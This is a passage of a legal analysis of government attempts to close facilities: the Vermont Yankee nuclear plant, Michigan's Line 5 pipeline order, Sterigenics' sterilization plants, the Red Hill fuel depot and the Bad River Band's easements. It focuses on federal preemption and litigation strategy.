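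The refusal left Entergy uncertain, but the company bought the fuel and could keep the plant running because the deadline was still eight months away. An operator that must shut down at once is in a much weaker position while it waits for trial.

### The permanent injunction and the gap in it

Murtha heard the case without a jury from September 12 to 14. On January 19, 2012, he held that federal law preempted Act 160 and the provision of Act 74 that required a vote on storage after March 2012. He permanently barred the state from using either to close the plant. The challenge to Act 189 was moot because the audit was finished. He also ruled for Entergy on the Commerce Clause and found the Federal Power Act claim premature. Shumlin said he still believed retiring the plant was in Vermont's interest, according to ENR's *After Judge Rules State Cannot Shut Nuke Plant, Vermont Weighs Options*.

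The injunction blocked Act 74's requirement for a new vote but did not mention a neighboring clause that also limited storage. Under that clause, the Board's existing permission covered only fuel from operations up to March 21, 2012. On February 22 the state suggested in a court filing that the clause still gave it authority over the plant's spent fuel. Entergy then filed a motion with Murtha, listed in the State of Vermont's *Special Appendix* (2012) as an expedited motion for an injunction pending appeal. On March 19, two days before the deadline, he also barred the state from using that clause to close the plant.

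An operator can evidently win a case like this and still come within two days of losing the plant. A closure that rests on several permits still stands if the court's order does not cover all of them.

Vermont appealed. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, decided on August 14, 2013, a three-judge Second Circuit panel upheld both injunctions against closing the plant. Judge Christopher Droney wrote the opinion.

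### How the courts read the legislative record

The texts of Acts 74 and 160 gave mostly lawful reasons. Act 160 cited the state's need for power, the economics and environmental effects of storing waste, and the choice between energy sources. Vermont asked the judges to accept those reasons, much as the Supreme Court had accepted California's. The judges declined, partly because Act 160 also called for studies of "public health issues" connected with storing waste. The act did not define the phrase, which gave them a reason to look at what legislators had said.

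The legislature's intent was hard to establish. Vermont's part-time legislature does not produce formal committee reports or normally transcribe its hearings, and the House does not record floor debates. Judge Murtha worked from hours of audio. Vermont argued that such an incomplete record could not show what the whole legislature intended, and the appeals court answered that poor record-keeping does not protect a statute from scrutiny.

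The tapes contained damaging remarks. At a hearing on Act 160, the chairman of the Public Service Board warned a Senate committee that the word "safety" in a draft could cause a preemption problem. "Okay, let's find another word for safety," the committee's chair replied. During the work on Act 74, one House member told another that they could talk only about "economics and aesthetics", and a third praised the committee for findings that had been "emasculated and sanitized". At a hearing on Act 189, a Department official handed out a sheet titled "Everything You Wanted to Ask About Preemption But Shouldn't".

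Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a legislator who removes the word "safety" after learning that the state cannot regulate radiation may simply be obeying the law. Murtha accepted this. He distinguished remarks that showed a responsible awareness of the limits on state power from remarks that showed what legislators wanted to do, and found many of the second kind. Two of these are hard to read as efforts to stay within the law. One senator asked whether federal authorities would overturn the act because it was based on safety, and added, "That's all it's going to be based on." Another, referring to the issues they were sending to the Board, said "these really are about safety issues".

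Murtha's reasoning about the remarks on money was weaker. Senators complained more than once that Entergy could win a new license without having to sell Vermont "a kilowatt of power", and they wanted bargaining leverage. That sounds like an ordinary economic motive. Murtha concluded instead that the demand for cheap power came from safety concerns, because legislators wanted compensation for living with the risk. Some of them did say that, but a state with no fear of radiation would also want cheap electricity.

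The two courts disagreed about who had to prove what. Murtha borrowed a test from discrimination and free speech cases. Once Entergy showed that safety was one motive, the state had to show it would have passed the acts anyway. The Second Circuit rejected this test and kept the burden on Entergy throughout. It asked whether radiological safety was the legislature's primary purpose, and held that the record met "any conceivable standard". Neither court relied on the 2010 debate about the leak to decide why the legislature had acted in 2005 and 2006.

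On appeal, the State of Vermont's *Reply Brief* argued that Murtha had searched for the legislature's "true motive" in the statements of individual members, which the Supreme Court had refused to do in the California case. The appeals court acknowledged that the California decision was unclear about how much weight to give legislative history, but it refused to take the acts' stated reasons at face value.

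### Closing a plant by doing nothing

The courts were also troubled by how Act 160 worked. Under the earlier arrangement, Entergy would have petitioned the Board. If the Board had refused out of fear of radiation, Entergy could have taken the Board's written findings to the Vermont Supreme Court and argued that federal law preempted the refusal. State law also kept a license in effect until an agency had finished considering its renewal.

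Under Act 160 the certificate would lapse unless both houses passed a bill. Legislators did not have to vote or, if they did, give reasons. If they left the petition unanswered because they feared an accident, Entergy would have no decision to appeal. The Supreme Court had observed in 1994 that a legislature's failure to pass a special law "is itself unreviewable". Vermont's lawyers illustrated the problem at the hearing in June 2011, when they argued that the Senate's vote on S.289 was no action at all, and that Acts 74 and 160 were themselves the decision to close the plant.

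Act 160's timing made the operator's position worse. The act required a petition at least four years in advance, but legislators serve two-year terms and any of them could reopen the question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont noted that if the legislature did not act, the operator could not be sure until the last day of its certificate whether the plant could keep running.

The appeals court dealt with this by judging Act 160 on its face. Courts usually prefer to wait until officials have applied a law to somebody, because a law that could be misused may turn out to be harmless in practice. Here there would be no later case, so if the judges had waited, no court would ever have determined whether Vermont had closed the plant for a forbidden reason.

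The lack of review explains why the courts took up the case when they did and why they were suspicious, but it was not a separate ground for striking the acts down. Murtha wrote that the legislature's power to kill a petition by not acting on it was a problem only if it had a preempted purpose, and the appeals court agreed that a state may move a decision from an agency to its legislature without being preempted. A state that set up the same process with a convincing economic record might be able to keep it.

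### Why the energy-planning reasons failed

Vermont said that closing the plant would help it use more renewable power and find cheaper sources, either of which would have been a lawful reason. The Second Circuit found neither plausible because the electricity business had changed since the California case.

In the 1970s, a typical utility generated its own power and sold it to customers who had no other supplier, so California had an obvious interest in sparing them the cost of a reactor's spent fuel. During the 1990s, Congress and federal regulators required owners of transmission lines to carry other companies' power. Many plants became merchant generators, which sell wholesale to any buyer. Vermont Yankee became one after the 2002 sale and sold its power in a market covering all of New England.

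Vermont's utilities did not have to buy from the plant once their contracts ended in 2012. They could buy elsewhere if the plant's power was expensive, and the state could order them to buy more wind or hydropower. Closing the plant would not give them more sources to choose from. Vermont had also weakened its case in 2011, when regulators let one of its utilities buy power from the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. The Board's earlier findings weakened it further. In 2002 the Board had said that fossil fuel plants would have to replace much of Vermont Yankee's output, and in 2006 that the replacement power would probably cost more.

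A third argument was that Vermont might have to pay to clean up the site if Entergy went bankrupt. The court gave this little weight because NRC rules require owners to set money aside for dismantling their plants and to report on those funds.

The court's answer on cost is convincing, but its answer on renewables is less complete. A former state energy planner had testified that closing the plant would free up space in the market for other generators. The court responded to this claim about what investors would build by listing what utilities could already buy. A large plant with low running costs can discourage new competitors even when nobody has to buy from it. Vermont would still have needed evidence that its legislators had this effect in mind, and the tapes mostly pointed to other motives.

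The judges added in a footnote that a merchant plant's status does not rule out every economic argument a state could make. But it does remove the best one, protecting captive customers from an expensive reactor. A state has much more trouble explaining why it must close a plant whose power nobody in the state is obliged to buy.

### What Vermont lost and what it kept

The court invalidated all of Act 160 and the two storage limits in Act 74, so Vermont could not use them to close the plant. The court found a permanent injunction appropriate partly because Entergy could not have recovered damages from the state for a wrongful shutdown.

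Vermont did win on the Commerce Clause. Murtha had found that state officials meant to make a new certificate depend on a contract for power at below-market prices, and he had barred them from doing so. He relied on a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court struck down New Hampshire's attempt to stop a power company from exporting its electricity. The appeals court distinguished that case because New Hampshire had issued an order, whereas Vermont and Entergy had not signed any new contract for a court to examine. It also noted that Vermont wanted a good price for its own utilities but, as far as the record showed, had not tried to stop other states from negotiating one. The court held that this claim was premature, reversed Murtha's ruling on it and lifted that injunction, but warned that some possible contracts would probably be illegal. It agreed with him that Entergy's Federal Power Act claim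 was also premature, and said that the company should first take any such contract to the federal energy regulator.

Vermont still had some power over the plant. The Board had yet to decide whether to issue a new certificate, and Murtha had said that he was not limiting the state's ability to refuse one on grounds that federal law allowed. Officials could also keep bargaining over price. But the state could no longer close the plant without giving a reason that a court could check.

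According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis site, the decision would probably matter only in nuclear cases because it depended on the Supreme Court's reading of the Atomic Energy Act. That is right about the holding, but the decision's treatment of legislative records could apply more widely, because it drew on earlier decisions about tobacco advertising and workplace safety.

### Judge Carney's reluctant agreement

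Judge Susan Carney joined the ruling reluctantly. In a separate opinion, Carney (2013) wrote that Congress had probably not intended this result. She attributed the result to a few words in the California decision, where the Supreme Court had said that a moratorium on nuclear construction "grounded in safety concerns" would be preempted. She had to follow those words, but she doubted that they reflected the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress" that courts normally look for before displacing a state's traditional powers.

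Like Justice Blackmun in the California case, Carney distinguished rules on how to run a plant safely from a decision on whether to have one, and she applied the distinction to a plant whose license was running out. Congress clearly meant to stop a state from requiring a particular backup generator, for example, and she agreed that the cask requirements attached to Act 74 were preempted. But the rest of Vermont's acts imposed no safety standards and mainly changed who decided whether the plant would keep operating.

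She had good evidence that states retain some say at that point. The NRC's own environmental report on Vermont Yankee said that once the agency renewed a license, state regulators and the owners would "ultimately decide" whether the plant kept running, based on matters such as the need for power. She also noted that the parties had identified no case in which the Supreme Court had used the Atomic Energy Act to strike down a state statute or a damages award.

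Her other objections were practical. She thought no legislature could discuss a nuclear plant without thinking about safety, so a rule that strikes down laws because legislators discussed it could leave states unable to legislate on nuclear power at all. She shared the worry that the test encourages legislators to hide their motives, and called the incentive "irresistible". She also objected that, although the plant sold its power across New England, only Vermonters would face the financial consequences if Entergy failed to provide for its own collapse.

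The majority's answer to Carney must be that a state's decision not to have a plant can intrude on federal authority more than she suggested. For an operator, a ban on its reactor differs little from demands it cannot meet. If the NRC finds a plant safe enough to run for twenty more years and a state closes it as too dangerous, the state has overruled the NRC on safety, which Congress left to the NRC. Carney admitted that Vermont's acts might allow a refusal based on safety alone and might "foil judicial review" of it. She would have accepted that as part of a state's right to change its mind at "a natural inflection point" in the life of a plant.

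Under her position, a state could not close a reactor halfway through its license because an inspection had alarmed it, but it could let the plant close when the license expired and say honestly why. She wrote that the decision seemed to "invite a reconsideration" of the California ruling, which only the Supreme Court could undertake. Six years later, in the Virginia uranium case, Gorsuch criticized the search for motives, but he did not overturn the rule that had bound her.

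### Entergy closes the plant itself

On August 27, 2013, thirteen days after winning the appeal, Entergy announced that it would close Vermont Yankee at the end of 2014. It said the plant no longer made economic sense. Cheap natural gas had lowered wholesale electricity prices, and a plant with a single small reactor was expensive to run. The company also complained that the regional market was badly designed and paid it too little.

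The plant thus closed anyway, because of the same market that had defeated Vermont's arguments in court. As a merchant generator, Entergy could rebut the claim that Vermonters were stuck with its costs, but it also had no captive customers to cover those costs when prices fell. The dispute with the state may have made this worse, since a plant without long contracts has to sell at market prices. Entergy had told Murtha in 2011 that it could sell power for delivery after March 2012 only under contracts that would lapse if the plant closed, and that such contracts were worth less.

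Entergy shut the reactor down for good on December 29, 2014, two years and nine months after the date Vermont had chosen.

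## Line 5: five years of litigation over a governor's shutdown order

Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, ordered Enbridge to stop using its Line 5 pipes under the Straits of Mackinac. She gave safety as her reason, a word Vermont's legislators had tried to keep out of their case against a reactor, even though federal pipeline law expressly forbids states to set safety standards. A federal judge struck down the order in December 2025, more than four and a half years after the deadline she had given Enbridge.

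### The order and the missed deadline

Line 5 crosses the Straits in two parallel pipes, each 20 inches wide. A tugboat anchor hit them in 2018, denting the line in at least three places without breaking it. In June 2020 the state learned that cables or anchors had struck both pipes, damaging their coating and one of their supports. Attorney General Dana Nessel, who had sued Enbridge a year earlier, then won a state court restraining order that shut the line until the company met safety requirements, according to PBS's *Supreme Court rules for Michigan*.

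Whitmer and her natural resources director, Daniel Eichinger, issued their own notice on November 13, 2020. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan, the notice gave two legal grounds for ending the 1953 easement. One was the public trust doctrine, under which a state holds the beds of its navigable waters for public uses such as fishing and boating. The officials said the easement had been void from the start because Michigan never formally found that it would serve those uses, and that pumping oil through exposed pipes beneath busy shipping lanes violated the trust in any case.

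The other ground was breach of contract. The easement has no expiry date, but the state can terminate it if Enbridge fails to correct a breach within 90 days of written notice. The officials said the company had not supported the pipes at least every 75 feet, maintained their coating or kept to a limit on how sharply they could bend. They also concluded that it had broken a general promise to use "the due care of a reasonably prudent person".

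The notice told Enbridge to stop by May 12, 2021, and then to decommission the pipes permanently. Enbridge kept pumping without needing a stay, because Michigan could not enforce the notice without a court order and dropped the lawsuit it had filed to get one. According to the State of Michigan's *Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2026), the officials have not tried to enforce the notice since. House (2026) reported in *Where things stand in Michigan's Line 5 saga* that the pipes were still carrying oil in August 2026.

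### Three lawsuits and the fight over removal

| Suit | Where and when it began | What it seeks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nessel v. Enbridge* | State court, June 2019 | To void the easement and stop the pipeline | Undecided, in state court |
| The governor's suit | State court, November 2020 | To enforce the notice | Dropped in late 2021 |
| *Enbridge v. Whitmer* | Federal court, November 2020 | To block the notice | Enbridge won in December 2025; Michigan has appealed |

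A defendant sued in state court can move the case to federal court, a step called removal, if the case raises a suitable question of federal law. The defendant normally has 30 days to do this. Enbridge received Nessel's complaint on July 12, 2019, missed the deadline and spent the following months arguing motions in state court. When the governor sued, Enbridge removed her case on time.

In November 2021 Judge Janet Neff of the federal district court in western Michigan ruled that the governor's case belonged in federal court because it depended on federal statutes and a treaty with Canada. Whitmer dropped the suit, which left Nessel's case, still in state court, as Michigan's main way to close the pipes. Fifteen days later Enbridge removed that case to federal court too, although it had received the complaint 887 days earlier. Neff excused the delay. She thought Michigan was seeking an "unfair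 advantage" by abandoning one suit to pursue a similar one in a court it preferred.

The Sixth Circuit reversed her on June 17, 2024 (Graham, 2024, *Federal appeal court returns Enbridge Line 5 case to Michigan*), and refused a rehearing that August (Michigan Public, 2024). Enbridge then went to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously against the company on April 22, 2026. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Congress had attached detailed exceptions to the 30-day limit, so judges could not add a general one for cases where it seemed fair to allow a late filing. She also said Congress wanted the parties to settle early and conclusively which court would hear a case, but in this case that took four years and four months.

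Nessel's victory put her case back where it had been in 2020. Both sides had asked the state court to decide the case without a trial. The *Joint Appendix* (2025), a later court filing, recorded that the court had not ruled on either request and that the parties had exchanged no evidence. In August 2025 the state judge, James Jamo, had refused Enbridge's request to pause the case, according to WKAR (2025). A year later he still had not ruled on whether the pipeline must close.

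### Immunity and abstention

Michigan was responsible for much of the delay in Enbridge's own suit. More than a year and a half after the company sued, Whitmer and Eichinger asked the district court to dismiss the case on sovereign immunity grounds, arguing that Enbridge was in effect suing Michigan for control of its lakebed. That dispute lasted until the Sixth Circuit rejected the argument in April 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear Michigan's appeal on March 30, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Michigan Case Against Enbridge* (2026), three months after the state had lost on the merits.

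The officials also asked Judge Robert Jonker, who decided Enbridge's suit, to abstain while a state court decided a related case, but he refused. Under Sixth Circuit precedent, a federal judge need not abstain when a preemption claim is "facially conclusive", meaning the judge can decide it without interpreting state law or finding facts. Jonker had to decide whether federal law preempted the notice before he could decide whether to abstain, so his refusal to abstain is sound only if his preemption ruling is.

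Both sides had good reason to care which court heard the dispute. A state judge would probably start with Michigan property law and ask whether the easement was valid and whether Enbridge had violated it. A federal judge could start with preemption and never reach those questions, as Jonker did. The delay hurt only the state, because Enbridge kept shipping oil while the courts considered each procedural point, including the ones it lost.

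### Why an order to stop counted as a safety standard

On December 17, 2025, Jonker granted Enbridge summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and barred the officials from enforcing the notice. He relied mainly on the Pipeline Safety Act's preemption clause, which prohibits states from adopting or keeping their own safety standards for pipelines that cross state lines. Michigan argued that a safety standard is a technical rule for designing, building or running a pipeline, and that an order to leave state land is not such a rule.

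Jonker began with the Act's requirement that the Secretary of Transportation write safety standards for every stage of a pipeline's life, including design, testing, operation and replacement. Those standards must be meant partly to protect the environment. He concluded that "safety standards" has the same broad meaning in the clause that restricts the states. An order to "cease operation" regulates operation, and the stated reason in the notice was the risk of an oil spill.

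He found further support in the power of the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, to close a line that poses an imminent hazard. In his view, the federal government, not a state, decides whether to close an interstate pipeline for safety reasons. Congress had also responded to the 2018 anchor strike by requiring operators to assess the danger from anchors. He also thought it odd that, under Michigan's reading, states and cities could shut a whole pipeline when earlier decisions had prevented them from requiring a safety test or an emergency plan.

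That last argument is persuasive, but the textual one has a gap. The preemption clause mentions only standards. A standard is normally something an operator can meet, and the public trust part of the notice gave Enbridge nothing to meet. PHMSA's power to issue emergency orders also comes from a different section of the Act than its power to set standards. Jonker filled the gap with earlier decisions that had read the clause as barring states from regulating interstate pipeline safety at all.

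### The earlier shutdown cases

Three of those decisions involved attempts to stop a working pipeline. One was *Olympic Pipe Line Co. v. City of Seattle* (2006), which followed a 1999 pipeline explosion that spilled more than 230,000 gallons of gasoline and killed three people. Part of the pipeline system ran under Seattle's streets by agreement with the city. Before renewing the agreement, Seattle demanded a hydrostatic test, which fills the pipe with pressurized water to find weak points. The company refused, and the city told it to stop operating within 60 days. The Ninth Circuit held that federal law preempted the agreement's safety terms and that Seattle could not enforce its shutdown.

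Seattle replied that the company had knowingly agreed to the terms. The court answered that preemption is "a power of the federal government", so a company has no right of its own to waive. By that reasoning, Entergy's promises to Vermont not to claim preemption also had no legal force. A state cannot gain the power to close a facility by making the owner agree in advance, at least where that power depends on safety rules reserved to the federal government.

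*Kinley Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1993) involved a pipeline that had run for 20 years without the permit Iowa required. When the company applied for one, Iowa denied it and ordered the company to stop operating the pipeline. The Eighth Circuit held that federal law preempted the permit program itself, so Iowa could not shut the pipeline down for noncompliance.

The case closest to Michigan's is *Williams Pipe Line Co. v. City of Mounds View* (1987). A Minnesota county asked a federal court to stop a pipeline because the company had allegedly broken a 1957 agreement to use county land. The county argued that, like any landowner, it could set conditions and enforce them. The judge thought federal law probably preempted that claim, because there could be no national standard if every landowner along a pipeline enforced a different one. But he was ruling only on a preliminary injunction,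 and a district court's decision does not bind the Sixth Circuit.

Jonker also relied on *Couser v. Shelby County* (2025), a case about a planned carbon dioxide pipeline. Two Iowa counties had set minimum distances between the pipeline and buildings or other sites, and had required the developer to file emergency plans. The Eighth Circuit struck down both requirements, holding that the distance rules were safety standards because safety was their "primary motivation". According to the State of Michigan, the judges split two to one on the distance rules, and two other federal appeals courts have taken the opposite view.

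*Couser* brings something like the nuclear purpose test into pipeline law, although the Pipeline Safety Act does not mention purposes. Michigan objects in its brief, quoting Justice Gorsuch's remark in the Virginia uranium case that preemption depends on what a state did, not why. It also asks whether the motive that counts should be the governor's or that of the officials who granted the easement in 1953. The objection has force against *Couser*, but it helps Michigan less here because the notice discussed the danger of a spill at length, so no judge had to search for a hidden motive.

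### Why the other defenses failed

Michigan argued that it was only enforcing a contract. Jonker replied that every condition the state accused Enbridge of breaking was a safety standard, as the state's lawyers had conceded at the hearing. The easement was older than federal pipeline safety law, but Congress had barred states from continuing old standards as well as adopting new ones.

He responded to the public trust argument that the officials were using the doctrine to make safety judgments. The doctrine is a general rule that does not mention pipelines, but if a state could invoke it whenever it thought a pipeline threatened public waters, operators would face a different test in every state.

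This argument works well against the claim that Enbridge's current operations violate the trust, but less well against the claim that the easement was void from the start because Michigan failed to make a required finding in 1953. Jonker said that making the finding would have required officials to consider the pipeline's risk to the environment. Michigan replies that the requirement governs how state officials convey land and imposes no duties on a pipeline operator. Michigan's description seems more accurate. It might still lose on this point in state court, because the easement records the state's opinion that the pipeline would benefit "all of the people of the State of Michigan".

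Finally, the officials argued that they had only decided where the pipeline could go, and that the Act's exception for "location or routing" left this to the states. Jonker limited the exception to new facilities. Michigan had chosen the location in 1953, he wrote, and if it could choose again whenever it became worried about a spill, the exception would defeat the rule. PHMSA had also described the exception in terms of new pipelines in a 1995 letter. As Michigan points out, the statute doesn't distinguish between new and existing pipelines, but Michigan's reading would let any state close any pipeline by calling the closure a change of route.

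### The foreign affairs ground

Jonker gave a second, independent reason for his decision. The federal government conducts foreign policy, and a state action that interferes with it can be preempted even without a statute to that effect. In the leading case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that forced insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies because it conflicted with agreements the president had made with European governments.

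Line 5 ends in Ontario, so it is also covered by a 1977 treaty between Canada and the United States. The treaty bars public authorities in either country from taking measures that would impede the flow of oil through cross-border pipelines, with exceptions for emergencies and for regulations that treat all pipelines alike. In October 2021 Canada invoked the treaty's dispute procedure, which begins with negotiation and can end in binding arbitration. The two governments were still negotiating when Jonker ruled.

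Canada and the United States both supported Enbridge in court. Canada argued that the treaty preempted the notice and that losing Line 5 would devastate its economy. The Justice Department filed a statement in September 2025 that favored preemption but asked Judge Jonker not to interpret the treaty. He mostly took that advice and relied on the two governments' stated policies. Both wanted the oil to keep flowing and said a forced shutdown would interfere with that policy. Jonker wrote that he could find no other case in which every affected country had stated its position so clearly.

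He added that the notice would be preempted even without an express federal policy, because pipeline safety is not a traditional state responsibility and Michigan had already disturbed relations with Canada. But he relied on the Pipeline Safety Act for the first point. If the appeals court decides that the Act leaves Michigan free to end the easement, this argument will also lose much of its support.

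Michigan responds by citing *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which the Supreme Court let Texas proceed with a death penalty case against a Mexican national despite an International Court of Justice ruling and a presidential memorandum. Michigan reads the case to mean that a president's policy cannot displace state law without a treaty or statute behind it, and it treats *Garamendi* as a narrow exception for settling international claims. It also argues that the treaty itself preserves ordinary "requirements, terms and conditions", including the need for a valid easement, and that private companies cannot sue to enforce the treaty. A group of Professors of Foreign Relations Law (2026) has urged the appeals court to reverse.

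This ground looks more fragile than the first. Michigan says the previous administration suggested that stopping a pipeline without a valid easement would be consistent with American foreign policy. If a judge may treat the current administration's position as decisive, the same state order could be lawful under one president and preempted under the next. The effect on Canada is also partly a question of fact. Jonker accepted that closing the Straits section would close all of Line 5, but Michigan says the other 641 miles could still carry some products. It also says the refineries Line 5 supplies could get the same volumes by other means with modest construction.

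### Michigan as landowner

Michigan's best argument on appeal is that it owns the lakebed. Congress let a federal agency grant rights-of-way for natural gas pipelines, but no agency can grant them for oil pipelines, so an oil company has to bargain with each landowner or use a state's eminent domain procedures. Michigan argues that a private owner who had granted the 1953 easement could have ended it when Enbridge broke its conditions. The Pipeline Safety Act would not have prevented this, because its preemption clause applies only to state authorities.

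Michigan asks why Congress would have wanted to treat public landowners worse than private ones. The Supreme Court has held that federal law does not ordinarily preempt a state that manages its property as a private owner could. Michigan also cites two appeals court decisions about leases for radio antennas. A federal statute barred local governments from regulating radio emissions, but the courts let them enforce emission limits that their tenants had accepted.

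Enbridge replies that the clause names state authorities and that the easement's conditions cover the same subjects as federal safety rules. Michigan says the overlap proves little because the federal rules are minimums, and pipeline companies often promise private landowners more. As a fallback, Michigan argues that if federal law cancels the conditions, the whole easement should fail, since the state would not have granted it without them. Enbridge called that argument "farcical", but Jonker acknowledged at a hearing that removing the conditions would deprive the state of part of its 1953 bargain.

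The landowner argument supports only half of the notice, because Michigan was also acting as a government. Michigan claims to have acted as an ordinary owner only when it terminated the easement for breach, and it concedes in a footnote that only a state revokes an easement under the public trust doctrine. In the revocation half of the notice, Michigan invokes a duty to protect the public from a dangerous pipeline, which makes it look much more like a regulator.

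Jonker distinguished the Bad River Band's case in Wisconsin, where the tribe recovered land after Enbridge's rights to it expired, because Michigan's easement never expires. If the distinction holds, a state that grants a plain 20-year easement can refuse to renew it, while one that grants a permanent easement with strict safety conditions may be unable to enforce them. States negotiating new pipeline easements would be wise to rely on a short term rather than on extensive conditions.

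### The appeal

Whitmer appealed on January 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Governor Appeals Loss Over Enbridge's Line 5 Regulation* (2026). Her lawyers filed their opening brief in May, News From The States reported, and their reply on August 28. The United States and Canada have also filed briefs. Michigan wants the Sixth Circuit to reverse Jonker's ruling, or at least to set it aside and pause the federal case while the state one proceeds. Jones's *Line 5 Permits Face New Michigan Court Tests* (2026) reported that the easement litigation was still going on in November.

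The ruling's effect on Nessel's suit is unclear, as PBS noted. Jonker's injunction covers only the 2020 notice and names only the governor and the natural resources director. He also stressed that those officials had decided without a court that Enbridge was violating the law, whereas Nessel has asked a judge to decide. But the county in *Williams* had also gone to court, and it lost. Enbridge says Jonker has already settled that pipeline safety is a federal matter. Judge Jamo will have to consider the same preemption arguments if he finds that the easement is void.

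Barred from enforcing her notice, Whitmer wrote to Enbridge's outgoing chief executive in 2026 to urge the company to stop using the pipes and find an alternative, according to CBS News' *Whitmer urges Enbridge to shut down Line 5 within months*. She did not want to wait for Enbridge's proposed tunnel under the Straits, which could be a decade away.

The state still has some control over Enbridge's proposed tunnel. The federal government granted a key permit for it in August, but on November 24 the governor put the state permits on hold, citing the Michigan Supreme Court's July ruling (Michigan Advance, *Whitmer orders state to pause Line 5 tunnel permits over legal concerns*, 2026). By December 4 Michigan had denied a state permit that Enbridge needs (Mattalian, *Line 5 Pipeline Permit Challenges Continue Across the Great Lakes*, 2026). Blocking the tunnel will keep oil flowing through the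 existing lakebed pipes for longer, unless a court closes them or Enbridge finds another route.

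## Closure orders that held and indirect routes to closure

Vermont and Michigan lost in court, but other governments have had more success, either by ordering a closure directly or by refusing a permit or help the owner needed. Illinois shut a factory, Hawaii ordered the Navy to empty a fuel depot, and New York helped close two nuclear plants. In Wisconsin, a tribe has won a ruling that Line 5 must leave part of the tribe's reservation. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often closure orders succeed.

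### Sterigenics in Illinois and Georgia

Sterigenics uses ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer, to sterilize medical equipment. It had run a plant in Willowbrook, near Chicago, since 1984. According to the U.S. EPA, monitoring in 2018 showed high concentrations of the gas in the air nearby. On February 15, 2019, Illinois stopped the plant with a seal order.

The order cut off access to the ethylene oxide gas used for sterilization. The Illinois EPA announced that only people with its director's written authorization could reach the storage vessels. Sterigenics could not start a new sterilization cycle, so unlike Enbridge in Michigan, it had to stop first and litigate afterward.

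The agency acted under a state statute that lets it seal equipment in an emergency that endangers public health. A preemption defense was unlikely to succeed, because the federal Clean Air Act sets minimum standards and expressly lets states impose stricter ones. Within days, Sterigenics asked a federal judge to lift the seal, and the judge refused. In September 2019 a state judge approved a settlement that would have let the plant reopen with tighter pollution controls. But on September 30, after seven and a half months of closure, Sterigenics announced that it would not reopen. It blamed its failure to agree on a lease and the regulatory climate in Illinois. The state never had to defend its order at trial, and it might have struggled to keep the plant closed once the company had installed the new controls.

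Sterigenics won in Cobb County, Georgia, outside Atlanta, where it had another ethylene oxide plant. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the plant stopped operating in the summer of 2019, first to install pollution controls and then to wait for county permits. The county said the company needed a new occupancy permit to comply with fire safety rules. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the county's chairman gave in to federal pressure and let the plant reopen on a limited basis to sterilize protective equipment.

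Sterigenics sued on March 30 to remove the limits. Two days later a federal judge barred two county officials for 14 days from interfering with the plant and left the company "free to conduct its normal operations", according to the Cobb County Courier's *Sterigenics granted 14-day restraining order in suit against Cobb County*. A judge later ruled that the plant could keep operating and that the county's demand for a new permit was unfair, 11Alive reported.

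The danger was much the same in Illinois and Cobb County. The day before the Georgia restraining order, the EPA's inspector general had criticized the agency for not informing people who lived near such plants, including the one in Cobb County. But Illinois cited the emissions as the danger and used a statute written for such emergencies. Cobb County relied on an occupancy permit and fire rules, even though its residents also feared cancer, and this made its demand look like a pretext. The pandemic clearly helped Sterigenics get its restraining order, but it explains less about the later ruling, which depended on the permit.

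### Hawaii's order to the Navy at Red Hill

Red Hill was a Navy depot of 20 underground fuel tanks above an aquifer that supplies Honolulu with drinking water. In November 2021, people in military housing complained that their tap water smelled foul and had an oily sheen. The Navy stopped transferring fuel from the tanks on November 27, according to Stars and Stripes (2021), and its tests traced petroleum in the water to one of the three wells that fed its water system.

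On December 6, the Hawaii Department of Health's *Emergency Order* (2021) required the Navy to empty the tanks as well as suspend operations. The next day, Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro ordered a pause that included most of what the state wanted but not the removal of the 150 million gallons of fuel, according to AviationPros' *Navy Fix for Hawaii Water Contamination Ignores State Order* (2021).

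A state normally cannot give the Navy orders, because intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors. Congress has waived that immunity for underground storage tanks, so federal agencies must obey state requirements for their tanks, including administrative orders, much as a private owner would. The president can exempt a tank for up to a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it, but President Biden did not use that power.

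The Navy therefore had to argue about state law. In the U.S. Navy's *[Amended] Prehearing Brief* (2022), its lawyers said that Hawaii's emergency statute did not authorize so broad an order. The argument was reasonable because the Navy had already stopped moving fuel, but the tanks still held enough to contaminate the aquifer badly if one leaked. After a hearing, the state upheld its order in January 2022. According to the Hawaii Department of Health's *DOH Upholds Hearings Officers Recommendation on Red Hill Emergency Order* (2022), the Navy had 30 days to submit a plan from an independent contractor. It then had to make the repairs needed to drain the depot safely, and remove the fuel within 30 days of finishing them.

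The federal government challenged the order in state and federal court that February. By the end of the month, Hawaii had declared the Navy out of compliance in a dispute over the independent contractor, according to the Hawai'i Free Press' *DoH* (2022). On March 7, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin decided to drain and permanently close Red Hill, and the federal government soon dropped its challenges. A second state order in May gave the Navy until June 30 to plan the draining and until November 1 to plan the closure, according to the Hawaii Department of Health's *New Red Hill emergency order sets expectations for safe defueling and closure* (2022).

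Crews began draining the tanks in October 2023 and had removed about 104 million gallons by the end of that year. The depot had stopped operating almost at once, but most of the fuel stayed above the aquifer for nearly two more years. No court decided whether the state's order was valid. The order was probably only part of the reason Red Hill closed, because Austin also had military reasons for closing it. He thought dispersed supplies suited the Pacific fleet better than a single large depot.

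### The Bad River Band's property claim

Enbridge's problem on the Bad River reservation came from two sets of easements with different end dates. Scudder (2026) explained in *Bad River Band of the Lake Superior Tribe of Chippewa Indians* that the Band agreed in 1992 to a 50-year easement across 13 parcels in return for $800,000. That easement lasts until 2043. Another 15 parcels belonged to individual Native American owners, and the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs would grant only 20-year easements across them. Those easements expired in June 2013, and the pipeline cannot use the 13 parcels without crossing these 15. By 2016 the Band had acquired shares in 12 of the 15.

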